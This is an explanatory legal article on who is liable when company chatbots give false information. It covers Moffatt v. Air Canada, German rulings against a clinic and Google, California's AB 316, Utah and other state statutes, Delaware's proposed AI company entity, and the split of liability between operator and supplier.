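# When a company says its chatbot is responsible for its own false statements: how courts, tribunals and regulators decide

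## The question, and the legal terms needed to answer it

Chatbot liability is the area of law that determines who is legally responsible when an automated assistant gives false information and harm follows. In a typical dispute, a customer asks the chatbot on a company's website about refunds, the chatbot describes a refund that the company does not offer, and the customer buys a ticket because of that answer. When the customer asks for the money, the company replies that the mistake was not its own. It may blame the software, which composed the answer without any employee's involvement, the firm that built the software, or the customer, who could have looked up the real policy elsewhere on the website.

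The best-known ruling on such a reply, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), went against the airline. In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled against a cosmetic clinic whose chatbot had given its doctors titles they did not hold. Other companies have won, and a company can win even if the judge treats everything the chatbot said as the company's own statement.

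### How a chatbot comes to contradict its own documents

Most current customer-service chatbots run on a language model, a program that a developer has trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment from likely continuations. Training gives the model little reliable information about one company's refund rules, so the company or its supplier adds documents. When a customer types a question, a search component finds the passages that seem closest to it in a store of web pages, FAQs and policies, and sends them to the model with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The model also receives the earlier conversation and a set of standing instructions, and a filter may check the finished text before the customer sees it.

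*Grahak-Nyay* (2025) describes a chatbot of this kind, built to help consumers with complaints. Its developers instructed the model to reply that it did not know when a question went beyond the documents. They still list false answers as a major concern, because models sometimes produce false text despite clear instructions. Such false statements are usually called hallucinations.

The reason is that the documents influence the wording of the answer without dictating it. As *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains, the model still chooses words by probability, so the common methods make contradictions rarer but cannot rule them out. A developer can restrict the output to exact passages from the documents, but the chatbot then loses most of its ability to converse and can still quote the wrong passage.

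*FaithfulRAG* (2025) reports that contradictions are especially likely when the documents conflict with what the model learned in training. For example, if most airline pages in the training text allow a certain refund after travel and this airline's page forbids it, the model may give the more common rule. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists two further conflicts. The documents may disagree with each other, as when last year's policy is still in the document store. The model's own knowledge may also be inconsistent, so that rewording a question changes the answer.

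The Hamm clinic's chatbot is a fair example. The clinic said its supplier had trained the chatbot only on the clinic's website texts and FAQs, and both sides agreed that these contained no false claim about the two managing doctors. The website did advertise specialist titles held by other doctors at the clinic. The model may have transferred a title from one doctor to another, but nobody established the cause. After the complaint, the clinic had the chatbot changed to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the German word for a specialist doctor, and had a filter added to suppress the word in answers.

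Two 2026 studies give some indication of how often this happens. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, a test on anti-money-laundering paperwork, a model working alone invented or misquoted policy at a rate of 0.14. Giving it retrieved documents reduced the rate to 0.05, and adding further automatic checks reduced it to 0.02. Because the test used paperwork rather than conversation, the direction of the change matters more here than the figures. *Beyond Single-Policy*, by Liu, Hu and colleagues, studied conversations directly. People labeled 1,000 real exchanges from one company's deployed chatbots and found 17.4% of the answers wrong. The error rate was 9.4% where a single company policy governed the answer and 29.0% where several did. These figures include errors of every kind, not just false statements, and come from only one company. However, the team found the same pattern when it tested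 five models under controlled conditions. The models failed 2.4% to 4.2% of the time on requests involving one rule, and 15.9% to 49.3% of the time on requests designed to involve several. Newer models have since replaced these, so the exact rates will have changed.

So a company can know in advance that some of its chatbot's answers will be false without knowing which ones. From this, the company argues that nobody chose the false statement, and the claimant argues that the company chose to run a system that was bound to make some false statements.

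### Persons, statements and wrongs

Only a legal person can owe a duty or pay a debt. The term covers human beings and organisations, such as companies, that can hold rights, own property and be sued in their own name. A chatbot is not a legal person and owns nothing. If it alone were responsible for its false statements, a customer harmed by them would have nobody to sue.

A company can speak only through someone or something else, so the law needs a step called attribution, which treats a statement or an act as that of a particular person. When a shop assistant quotes a price, attribution makes it the shop's price. With a chatbot, there are usually two candidates. The operator is the company that offers the chatbot to the public, and the supplier is the company that built, configured or licensed it. In the Hamm case, the clinic was the operator and, by the clinic's account, an IT firm called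 Curia Consulting GmbH was the supplier. Google is both operator and supplier of its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results.

A claimant must also name a wrong, and different wrongs belong to different branches of law. A tort is a breach of a duty that the law imposes whether or not the parties have an agreement, such as the duty not to cause harm by carelessness. A breach of contract is a failure to keep a promise made in a binding agreement. A statutory breach is a violation of a rule made by a legislature, such as a ban on misleading advertising. The statute sets out who may enforce the rule and how.

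A chatbot's false statement about a refund can raise issues in tort, contract and statute. In tort, the customer asks to be put in the position they would have been in if the chatbot had not misinformed them. In contract, the customer asks for the refund itself, arguing that the chatbot's statement became part of the agreement. Under a statute, an authority may demand that the company stop making the false statement, even if no customer has lost money.

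### What companies argue

Companies seldom disclaim responsibility in public, and their arguments for doing so appear mainly in court files. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classified the reported responses to 6,893 AI incidents and found open denial or avoidance in only 3.3% to 4.4% of the records, depending on the database. The true share is surely higher, because the paper counts legal defences as litigation rather than denial, and silence is rarely reported.

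The separate-entity argument is that a chatbot is distinct from the company and responsible for its own words. It became famous through the Air Canada case, although the airline never put it that way. Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including chatbots. The tribunal interpreted this as suggesting that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity".

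A company can make the autonomy argument without claiming that its chatbot is a legal person. According to the Hamm judgment, which the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, the clinic argued that the chatbot's answers were not the clinic's conduct. It said that the chatbot calculates probabilities and nobody controls its individual answers, so they do not result from a human decision. The clinic added that nobody could tell whether the wording of the question, faulty training data or missing safeguards had caused the error.

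Other defences blame a real person or company instead of the chatbot. The clinic pointed to its supplier, which had worked only from accurate material, and argued that the clinic therefore had no reason to expect a false answer. Google pointed to its sources when two publishers sued it before LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, because AI Overviews had associated them with subscription scams. Google argued that its search engine merely displays other people's information and does not adopt it as its own.

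All three companies also argued, in some form, that users should check what the AI tells them. Air Canada said the passenger could have found the correct rule on another page of its site. The clinic said the public knows AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctor's profile anyway. Google said readers can follow the links and know they should.

These arguments concern two questions that arise in every case. The first is whose statement it is, and the second is whether that person is liable for it. The separate-entity and autonomy arguments concern the first. Blaming the supplier can concern either, since an operator may accept the statement as its own and still say that it took reasonable care. The user-should-check argument normally concerns the second, because a customer who ought to have checked may have had no good reason to rely on the answer. Google, however, used it for the first,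 arguing that readers who see the links understand that the content belongs to others.

The answer to the first question does not settle the second. LG München I treated the AI Overviews as Google's own statements, but it banned only eight of the ten assertions that one of the publishers had asked it to ban. Conversely, under German case law, a search engine that only links to someone else's unlawful page may have to act once it has received notice of an obvious violation, even though the page never becomes its own statement.

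California has written the same division into a statute. AB 316, a 2025 act, bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that it "autonomously caused the harm", according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a law firm's overview. Companies may still contest causation and foreseeability, or argue that others share the fault. The overview also suggests that the Canadian and German decisions may amount to strict liability, meaning liability that does not depend on carelessness. That goes too far for the Canadian decision, because the tribunal separately found, though only briefly, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care.

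### Who is bringing the claim

A customer who relied on a chatbot's false answer has the most natural claim, because the answer led to a purchase or a missed chance and the loss can be measured in money. The customer usually claims negligent misrepresentation, a tort in which one person makes a false statement without reasonable care and another reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss as a result. If the chatbot's words look like a promise, the customer can bring a contract claim instead.

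A person whom the chatbot has falsely described cannot use either theory. The Munich publishers had not believed the AI Overviews or bought anything because of them, but complained that other people might believe them. Such claimants need a law that protects reputation: defamation in the United States and Canada, and in Germany the right of personality, which also covers companies in a weaker form. They often want the statement removed more than they want money. They have to show what readers would understand the statement to mean, and it does not matter whether they should have checked anything themselves.

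Regulators and consumer associations have neither relied on the statement nor suffered from it, so they can act only if a statute lets them. Typically the statute prohibits misleading commercial practices, meaning business conduct likely to lead consumers to make decisions they would not otherwise have made. Verbraucherzentrale NRW is on Germany's list of associations with this power, and it did not have to show that any patient had believed the clinic's chatbot. The law does not give an association damages on behalf of the public. Verbraucherzentrale NRW obtained €260 for the cost of its warning letter and an order to stop, backed by a possible fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

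### How much a ruling counts

Most rulings on chatbot statements come from the lower end of the court system or from an early stage of a case. In Canada and the United States, a court must follow the courts above it. It may be persuaded by decisions from its own level or below, but need not follow them. German courts are formally freer, but in practice they follow the Federal Court of Justice, the highest civil court.

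The Civil Resolution Tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia. By statute it must work quickly and informally, and it may accept evidence that a court would exclude. It decided the Air Canada case on paper. The passenger had no lawyer, an employee spoke for the airline, and the airline supplied no information about what kind of chatbot it ran. The tribunal's order has the same force as a Provincial Court order once it is filed with that court, but no other court has to adopt the tribunal's reasoning. Business Law Today, a magazine of the American Bar Association, seems about right in calling the ruling "not a court decision" but still a helpful reminder to companies.

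The Munich trial court gave lengthy reasons, but its ruling is an interim injunction, which stops the conduct temporarily. To obtain one, a claimant has to make the facts credible but does not have to prove them fully. In this case, e-mails and a printout were enough to show that the AI Overviews had appeared. Full proceedings or an appeal may still end differently. In the United States, many rulings are made on a motion to dismiss, where the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim.

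The Hamm judgment on the clinic's chatbot is easy to overrate because it comes from a higher regional court, which normally hears appeals and whose views carry weight with the courts below it. The court heard this case at first instance, because a rule in force since October 2023 sends such association claims straight to that level. It expressly allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a case note by the law firm CMS, listed the judgment as not final in June 2026. That same month, DLA Piper knew of no comparable decision in the United States.

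## Whom to name: the chatbot, the company that runs it or the company that built it

A claimant needs a defendant that a court can summon and, if the claim succeeds, make pay. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes in *Agentic AI Part II* that AI systems cannot appear in court or pay damages. A chatbot has no address for delivering court papers and cannot hire a lawyer. A passenger who named only an airline's chatbot would lose before a judge considered the chatbot's statements.

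The law already treats many nonhuman things as legal persons, including corporations, municipalities and, for some purposes, ships, so a chatbot is not ruled out simply because it is a machine. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes the two leading theories of legal personhood. On the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything to which the law gives rights or duties, so almost anything could become one. On the bundle theory, personhood is a cluster of particular rights and duties, such as fundamental rights or liability for harm. Under both theories, someone must have granted the rights or duties. A company that calls its chatbot a separate entity would have to identify the statute or ruling that made it one, and no such statute or ruling exists in Canada, Germany or the United States.

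### A program is a tool, not a legal agent

A company might fall back on the weaker claim that its chatbot is something like an employee who went beyond instructions. This would bring in agency law, the rules on when one person's acts bind another. A legal agent is a person authorised to act for someone else, the principal. American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of these rules that the American Law Institute published in 2006. In a comment to section 1.04, the Restatement takes the position that a computer program can be neither principal nor agent and is, at present, an instrument of whoever uses it.

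*Agency Law in Cyberspace*, by Deborah DeMott, the Restatement's principal drafter, explains that an agent must be a person who can hold rights and owe obligations. A program can do neither, so the law views it much as it views a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency and business organisations, applies the rule even to a program that acts as an intermediary between two parties. The American statutes on electronic contracts use the term "electronic agent", but their official commentary explains that such an agent is a machine and the tool of the person using it.

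The rule can leave a company worse off than if its chatbot were an employee. An employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee who was pursuing private ends outside the job, which lawyers call a frolic. DeMott points out that a malfunctioning program offers no such escape. Its user, here the company running the chatbot, bears the consequences even if neither the user nor the designer could have anticipated the malfunction. The company therefore gains nothing by insisting that its chatbot is only software.

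The comparison with a typewriter is dated and imperfect, because a typewriter does not compose sentences. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) instead treat AI systems as "non-personal agents" whose conduct the law attributes to identifiable human principals. They argue that existing doctrines already attribute conduct in this way, including employers' liability for employees and the rules on electronic contracts. A customer given a false answer about a refund would sue the same company on either view. The choice could matter more in unusual cases, because a court that borrows the rules for human agents may also borrow their limits, such as the frolic exception.

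### State laws against AI personhood

Idaho and Utah have ruled out legal personality for AI by statute. Under the Idaho Code section *Personhood Status* (2023), enacted in 2022, AI, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". The Utah Code (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. Utah defines personhood to include legal obligations as well as rights, so a Utah court could not find that a chatbot owed a duty of its own, even if a company argued that it did.

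Neither law arose from concerns about customer service. Liebman recounts that Representative Tammy Nichols, who sponsored the Idaho bill, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots.

Other states are following, though the number is easy to overstate. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that have introduced or enacted laws denying AI consciousness, personhood or moral status, and includes North Dakota among those that have enacted one. According to Liebman, however, North Dakota's legislators removed the prohibition from their bill before passing it, leaving only a general definition of "person" for reading the state's statutes. The status of Tennessee's bill is unclear. AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) reported that both chambers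 had passed the bill, which excludes AI from the definition of a natural person, and sent it to the governor, while The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in late June.

The Regulatory Review objects that such laws are premature and close the question permanently, though a later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute. A more practical weakness in a chatbot dispute is that these laws defeat only the separate-entity argument, which was already failing. They do not affect the autonomy argument, which does not depend on the chatbot being a person.

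### What California's AB 316 changes

Under California's AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system "may not assert" in a lawsuit over harm from AI that the system "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff", and the argument "shall not be a defense". The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

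The three verbs cover everyone in the usual chain. The firm that trained the language model developed it, an IT firm that adapted the model for an airline probably modified it, and the airline used it. The section defines AI as a machine-based system, with a varying level of autonomy, that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A chatbot running on a language model easily fits this definition. A menu of prewritten replies probably does not, but the autonomy argument would make no sense for such a menu anyway.

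Subdivision (c) still allows a defendant to raise any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and to offer evidence of the comparative fault of another person or entity. Under the comparative fault rule, a court divides the loss according to each party's share of the blame. An airline in California could therefore argue that the passenger would have bought the ticket anyway, that nobody could have expected the error, or that the supplier had configured the chatbot badly.

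The version the legislature debated in spring 2025 lacked this list, and the industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) analysis records their fear that courts would exclude any evidence about the AI system that bore on causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The final text names all three kinds of evidence.

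The statute's own backers did not think it would change very much. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) analysis calls the autonomy argument a "theoretical defense" that apparently nobody had used in California and that would probably fail. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it anywhere. Its one example of an attempt was Air Canada, for which it relied on a news report that wrongly attributed the phrase about a separate legal entity to the airline. A supporters' letter from the University of San Diego (2025) told the governor that the bill merely clarified what even its opponents agreed the law should be.

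The text of the bill does not support TechNet's warning of strict liability for any harm associated with AI. The Senate committee noted that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, regretted that it did nothing to lighten this burden.

The statute's most immediate benefit is that a plaintiff can ask the judge to strike the autonomy argument at the start of the case, rather than spend money answering it. The statute may also matter more later. The Assembly committee expected that some AI systems would one day cause harm that nobody could trace to a human design choice, and a judge might find the autonomy argument more tempting in such a case than in a dispute over a refund.

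The line between the barred defence and foreseeability is likely to cause trouble. The Assembly committee quoted another committee's view that defendants would argue that the AI "acted unforeseeably", and that the bill was meant to block that argument. The legislature then added a subdivision that expressly preserves evidence about foreseeability. If the Hamm clinic had operated in California, it could not have argued that no human decided on the false title, but it could have argued that it had no reason to expect a false title, even though both arguments rest on the same facts.

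The test in negligence is generally whether a company could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, not the chatbot's exact words. Any company that reads about chatbots knows that they sometimes invent facts, which weakens the permitted plea that the error was unforeseeable. The plea has a better chance if the supplier had tested the system thoroughly and nobody had seen that kind of error before.

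### Utah's no-defence clauses

AB 316 refers to harm "to the plaintiff", which fits a customer's lawsuit better than an authority's lawsuit over a misleading statement, since the authority has suffered no harm. Utah's clause is written for lawsuits by authorities. Under section 13-77-102, in the Utah Code chapter *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), last amended in 2026, a business that violates a statute enforced by the state's Division of Consumer Protection cannot defend itself by arguing that generative AI "made the violative statement", committed the act or "was used in furtherance of the violation".

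The clause dates from 2024, when it was part of the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 149*, and only its cross-reference to the division's powers has changed since. It is broader than AB 316 because the business cannot rely on the AI's involvement at all, whether or not it describes the AI as autonomous. But it is also narrower, because it applies only to the statutes that the division enforces and so does not help a customer who sues in negligence.

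The same chapter requires some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with AI, and it protects those that do so clearly from penalties for breaking the disclosure rule. The protection covers only those penalties, so an operator that clearly discloses its chatbot is AI can still breach consumer law if the chatbot misstates a price.

In 2026 Utah extended the idea to defamation. Under the Utah Legislature's *Identity Protection Modifications* (2026), in force since May 6, the fact that generative AI created a communication is no defence to a claim of libel or slander. The act also requires the person defamed to send a written notice before suing, and limits them to actual damages if the publisher removes the content within ten days of receiving the notice.

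### The case for a separate legal identity

Some lawmakers and scholars have argued that the law should treat AI systems as separate legal entities, which it does not yet do. In the best-known proposal, the European Parliament asked the European Commission in February 2017 to consider, for the long term, a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would have to compensate for any damage they caused. The worry was that a robot that learns from experience might injure someone with no identifiable human at fault, leaving the victim with no one to claim from.

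The usual reply is that the victim needs money, which insurance or a compensation fund can supply without creating a new kind of legal person. If a robot had legal personality but no assets, the victim would be worse off, because the owner could blame the robot and avoid paying. The Australian legal scholar Michael Duffy, quoted in the California Senate committee's analysis, warns against any development that would let those who profit from AI avoid liability for what it does. The European Commission never proposed giving robots legal personality, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself took the opposite position, stating that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

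More recent proposals give the AI no legal personality and put a company around it instead. In July 2026, John Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez argued for such an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Nay, who also co-wrote *The Phantom Agent*, founded Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the plan. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and her office would collect the fees. Both have an interest in the plan's success, but their argument deserves an answer. They write that software already makes contracts and payments, and that a legal form would give injured parties a defined target for their claims and make the software's conduct traceable. They expect the activity to move offshore if no American state offers such a form.

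Under a draft dated June 2, 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), an AIC would be a company with exactly one owner, called the member, which could be a human being or a Delaware business entity. An AI agent would manage it day to day. The AIC could sue and be sued in its own name and would have to keep a registered agent in Delaware to accept court papers. A claimant who could not reach the registered agent could serve the Secretary of State instead.

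The draft also addresses claims that depend on what a defendant knew or intended. It presumes that the AIC knows any fact that its AI agent holds or can derive from its training, and that the AI agent intended its acts and the consequences that an ordinarily prudent individual would have foreseen. A claimant alleging a knowingly false statement would rely on those presumptions instead of having to prove a machine's state of mind. To make the scheme work, the draft has to depart from the Restatement. It defines "person" to include an AI agent when it acts as the company's manager, and it makes that manager an agent of the company.

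The member must put in enough cash at the start and add more whenever the AIC falls short. The AIC's assets must exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or securities it can sell quickly. If the member fails to pay in what it owes, a creditor may enforce the obligation.

In return, the member is generally not liable for the AIC's debts. But if the AIC was short of capital when the harm occurred, a claimant may again argue that it was merely the member's instrument or legal agent. Even if the AIC was fully capitalized, the member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or let the AIC do business that the member should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. The definition of a willful violation includes conduct by someone who "should have known" that the law prohibited it,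 which is broader than the ordinary meaning of "willful".

The AI manager must document every action in a signed record, and the participating business must keep its records for at least two years after its participation ends. These could be among the most useful provisions for someone harmed by a false statement, because the records might show why the chatbot made it. The Hamm clinic and its opponent never found out why the chatbot had produced the wrong titles.

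The draft allows AICs only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a committee may exempt a business from particular state rules. Each test must end within 24 months, and the whole program must end within 30 months. The sandbox excludes banking. Participants remain subject to criminal and consumer protection law, and they must tell anyone they transact with about the liability shield and how to complain. State officials can immediately suspend a participant and order its AIC dissolved.

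The trial would not cover an ordinary passenger buying a ticket, because a participant may test its AIC only with counterparties, and the draft defines a counterparty as an entity and excludes individuals. There is also some confusion about who would control litigation. The drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told the news outlet Spotlight Delaware (2026) that AI agents could file and defend lawsuits, but under the draft only the member may bring an action in the AIC's name to enforce its rights.

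None of this is law yet. Spotlight Delaware reported in June 2026 that the legislature would not consider the proposal until 2027, and the draft needs a three-fifths majority in each house. Ohio legislators have a bill that would prohibit the role Delaware's AI manager would hold. According to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), it would bar AI systems from owning property, bearing liability or holding a leadership position in a business.

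Even if Delaware adopts the plan, the defendant will still be a registered company with an address, an owner and money set aside for its debts, none of which Air Canada's chatbot had. An airline that wanted to put its chatbot behind such a company would have to register the company, fund it and warn the people dealing with it.

Whether a claimant gains from the arrangement depends on who else they could sue. A customer of a large airline already has a defendant that can pay, and would be worse off if they could sue only a thinly funded subsidiary. Zeberkiewicz describes the liability shield as the incentive for companies to take part. The arrangement would help claimants more when an AI agent trades for an owner nobody can find, though such an owner has little reason to register.

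### Operator or supplier

For now, the choice is between the companies behind the chatbot, and a customer will almost always start with the operator. Any contract for the ticket or the treatment is with the operator, and consumer statutes mainly regulate the business that deals with the public. A tort claim also fits the operator, because it put the chatbot on its website for customers to rely on and, under the Restatement's approach, uses the chatbot as an instrument. Customers also seldom know who built the chatbot.

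An operator rarely defeats a customer's claim by blaming its supplier. The Hamm clinic blamed its outside developer and still lost. An operator can have a better argument where the claim depends on carelessness, because choosing a competent supplier and testing its product are evidence of reasonable care. But that defence concerns the operator's own conduct, so an operator that never tested the chatbot cannot rely on the supplier's care.

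A claim against the supplier is harder because the supplier has usually promised the customer nothing. Common-law courts are also reluctant to find a duty of care between parties who have had no dealings with each other if the customer has suffered only pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury or damage to property. An IT firm that has never communicated with an airline's passengers can argue that it took on no responsibility towards them. A supplier's position is weaker if the chatbot's answer led to physical injury, or if the supplier offered the system to the public under its own name, as Google does with its AI Overviews.

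Treating AI as a tool can also protect the supplier. In *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*, decided in August 2026 by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, Amazon objected to Perplexity's AI-powered browser, which shopped on Amazon's website for users. According to the legal blog internetcases, the court treated the human user as the person accessing the website and Perplexity's technology as the tool, so Perplexity avoided liability. The case concerned computer-access statutes and does not settle who is liable for false statements, but it shows that calling a system a tool leaves open who was using it. When an airline's chatbot misinforms a passenger, the airline is unlikely to avoid liability by arguing that the passenger typed the question, because the airline chose the chatbot to answer on its behalf.

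If both companies are liable for the same loss, the claimant can often recover all of it from either one. Lawyers call this joint and several liability. The company that pays may then claim contribution, a payment from the other company based on its share of the blame. For example, if a customer loses $1,000 and a court finds the operator 70% at fault and the supplier 30%, the customer may collect the whole $1,000 from the operator, which can then recover $300 from the supplier. If the supplier has gone bankrupt, the operator, not the customer, bears the missing $300.

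The two companies can change this division by contract. Under an indemnity clause, one promises to cover the other's losses from certain claims. If the supplier had promised to indemnify the operator for false answers, it would owe the full $1,000 in the example. A contract can also require the operator to cover the supplier's losses, or cap what the supplier must pay. An operator should therefore read these terms before it launches a chatbot, when it may still be able to negotiate them. The contract binds only the two companies, so an airline cannot defend against a passenger's claim by pointing to its agreement with a software firm.

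AB 316 makes these arrangements more important in California. The operator and supplier may no longer blame the AI, but each may still present evidence that the other was at fault. If a claimant sues only the operator, the operator may bring the supplier into the case. Naming both from the start is seldom worth the extra work for a claim of a few hundred dollars. It makes more sense when the loss is large, when the operator may be unable to pay, or when only the supplier has the records that would explain the error.

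A supplier can also become directly liable because an operator has delegated a task to it. The leading example is *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case in a federal court in California. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and every employer rejected him. He sued Workday, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday argued that it was not the employer.

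In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed much of the case to continue. The federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Mobley had alleged that employers gave Workday their traditional task of rejecting some applicants and moving others forward, and the judge held that this was enough to make Workday their agent under those statutes. She distinguished software that mechanically applies an employer's own criteria from software that takes part in the decision. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. She did not find in either ruling that Workday had discriminated against anyone.

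The legal agent in this case was the company Workday, not its software, so the ruling is consistent with the Restatement. The ruling does not apply directly to false statements, because the judge was interpreting statutes that expressly mention agents. Its reasoning would be most useful to a customer disputing a decision. A supplier whose system decides which refund requests to reject is doing a job that the airline's own staff used to do, while one whose software only answers questions about refunds looks more like the maker of a tool.

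## Negligent misrepresentation: the Air Canada case

Jake Moffatt, the passenger in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, complained of relying on a false answer from the airline's chatbot and losing money as a result. Moffatt never used the words "negligent misrepresentation", but Christopher Rivers, the Civil Resolution Tribunal member who decided the case in February 2024, treated the complaint as a claim of that kind.

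### The chatbot's answer and the refused refund

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day Moffatt, whom the tribunal calls "they", looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. They asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced fares the airline offers after a death in the immediate family, and kept a screenshot of the reply. According to the chatbot, a customer who had "already travelled" could still get the reduced rate by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

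In that reply, the words "bereavement fares" linked to a page titled "Bereavement travel", where Air Canada ruled out requests made after the trip. Moffatt also phoned the airline that day to ask how large the discount was. By Moffatt's account, a representative said the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that the representative mentioned applying after the trip.

Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto that day for C$794.98 and, on November 16, a ticket home for C$845.38. They applied for the reduced fare on November 17, and the airline refused. In February 2023 Moffatt sent Air Canada the screenshot, and three days later a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative pointed out the link and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

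The tribunal treated the whole application as retroactive and did not discuss whether the request for the second ticket was on time. The application arrived before Moffatt flew home on November 18, so that request may not have been late even under the rule on the airline's page. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a paper on insuring AI losses, describes the policy as requiring an application before booking, which would make both requests late.

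### The airline's defence

Air Canada argued that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure, that its tariff (its standard terms of carriage) protected it, and that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". The tribunal read this last argument as a claim that the chatbot was a separate entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a fixed page or from the chatbot.

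Air Canada's own wording arguably went further than the tribunal's version of it. Because the airline's argument covered "servants", it would also have excused Air Canada for a wrong answer from its call centre.

Allan (2024), a law lecturer at the University of Otago, wondered in an e-mail discussion among private-law scholars whether the idea that a chatbot is responsible for its own statements came from defamation cases. Some courts, notably in England, have held that Google is not responsible for search results that appear without human intervention. The comparison does not help Air Canada much, because those results reproduced other people's pages, while its chatbot described the airline's own refund rules.

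The separate-entity argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a legal person. Hoyle (2024), an English barrister, pointed out that an airline gives a chatbot apparent authority to answer customers by putting it on its website. Under that doctrine, a company is bound by what someone says if it has presented that person to the public as speaking for it, even if the two have privately agreed otherwise.

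### Duty of care and the false statement

The tribunal took the elements of the tort from *Queen v. Cognos*, a 1993 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada about false statements in a job interview. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement carelessly, the claimant reasonably relied on it, and the reliance caused a loss. Each element must be more likely than not.

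The tribunal found in one sentence that a duty of care arose from the commercial relationship between a service provider and a consumer. Wong, in *Chatbots duty of care*, notes that the tribunal cited no authority for this. The finding is not surprising, though, since an airline that invites shoppers to ask about its fares can expect them to buy tickets based on the answers. Moffatt had not yet bought anything when they asked, but the applicant in *Cognos* had not yet taken the job either.

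The second element was the easiest to prove. Moffatt had the screenshot, Air Canada produced its own page with the opposite rule, and its representative had already conceded the point by e-mail. Without the screenshot, Moffatt would have had only their memory of the conversation, and Air Canada denied every allegation in its standard-form response.

### Carelessness

The tribunal's reasoning is thinnest on the third element. It found that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate", but did not identify anything the airline had done badly or failed to do. It then asked why customers should have to double-check a website, which is a point about reliance.

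Sookman (2024), a Canadian technology lawyer, calls this lack of explanation unfortunate. If a false answer is enough to prove carelessness, a company is liable for every false answer no matter how well it tested the chatbot, which is close to strict liability. The objection matters more for chatbots built on language models, because even careful testing cannot remove every error.

The criticism of the tribunal's reasons is fair, but the result is easier to defend. A judge may infer carelessness when only the defendant knows how a mistake happened and it offers no explanation. Moffatt could not inspect the chatbot, and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about it. The tribunal could have said that it was drawing an inference from this silence, as it did with the fare. Sookman suggests that the airline might have defended itself by explaining how it had trained and tested the chatbot, and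 expects later cases to focus on such evidence.

The chatbot also probably selected from answers that people had written in advance, rather than generating its own as most people who read about the case imagine. An Air Canada spokesperson told National Magazine, for *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, that the airline had developed it before generative AI became available. If the answers were prewritten, somebody put a wrong sentence into the system and nobody compared it with the policy page. That is ordinary carelessness, so the tribunal's inference is safer here than it would be for a language model.

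Sookman also places the case in an older line of decisions about programmed computers. He cites *State Farm v. Bockhorst*, in which an American federal appeals court in 1972 held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued, and *Century 21 v. Rogers*, in which a British Columbia judge wrote that "Liability is not avoided by automating the actions in question." Both courts reasoned that a computer carries out human instructions. This is less true of a language model, which can contradict the documents its operator gave it.

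A claimant facing such a system would need to look for carelessness somewhere other than the answer's wording. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) summarises the legal scholar Gerstner's list of ways a software maker can fall short, which include errors the developer could have detected, an inadequate or outdated knowledge base, and poor documentation or warnings. In a refund case, the claimant might ask whether the airline had left last year's policy in the document store, or had ever tested the chatbot with questions about refunds. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* identifies a similar weakness at Air Canada, where a correct policy existed but nothing tied the chatbot's answers to it.

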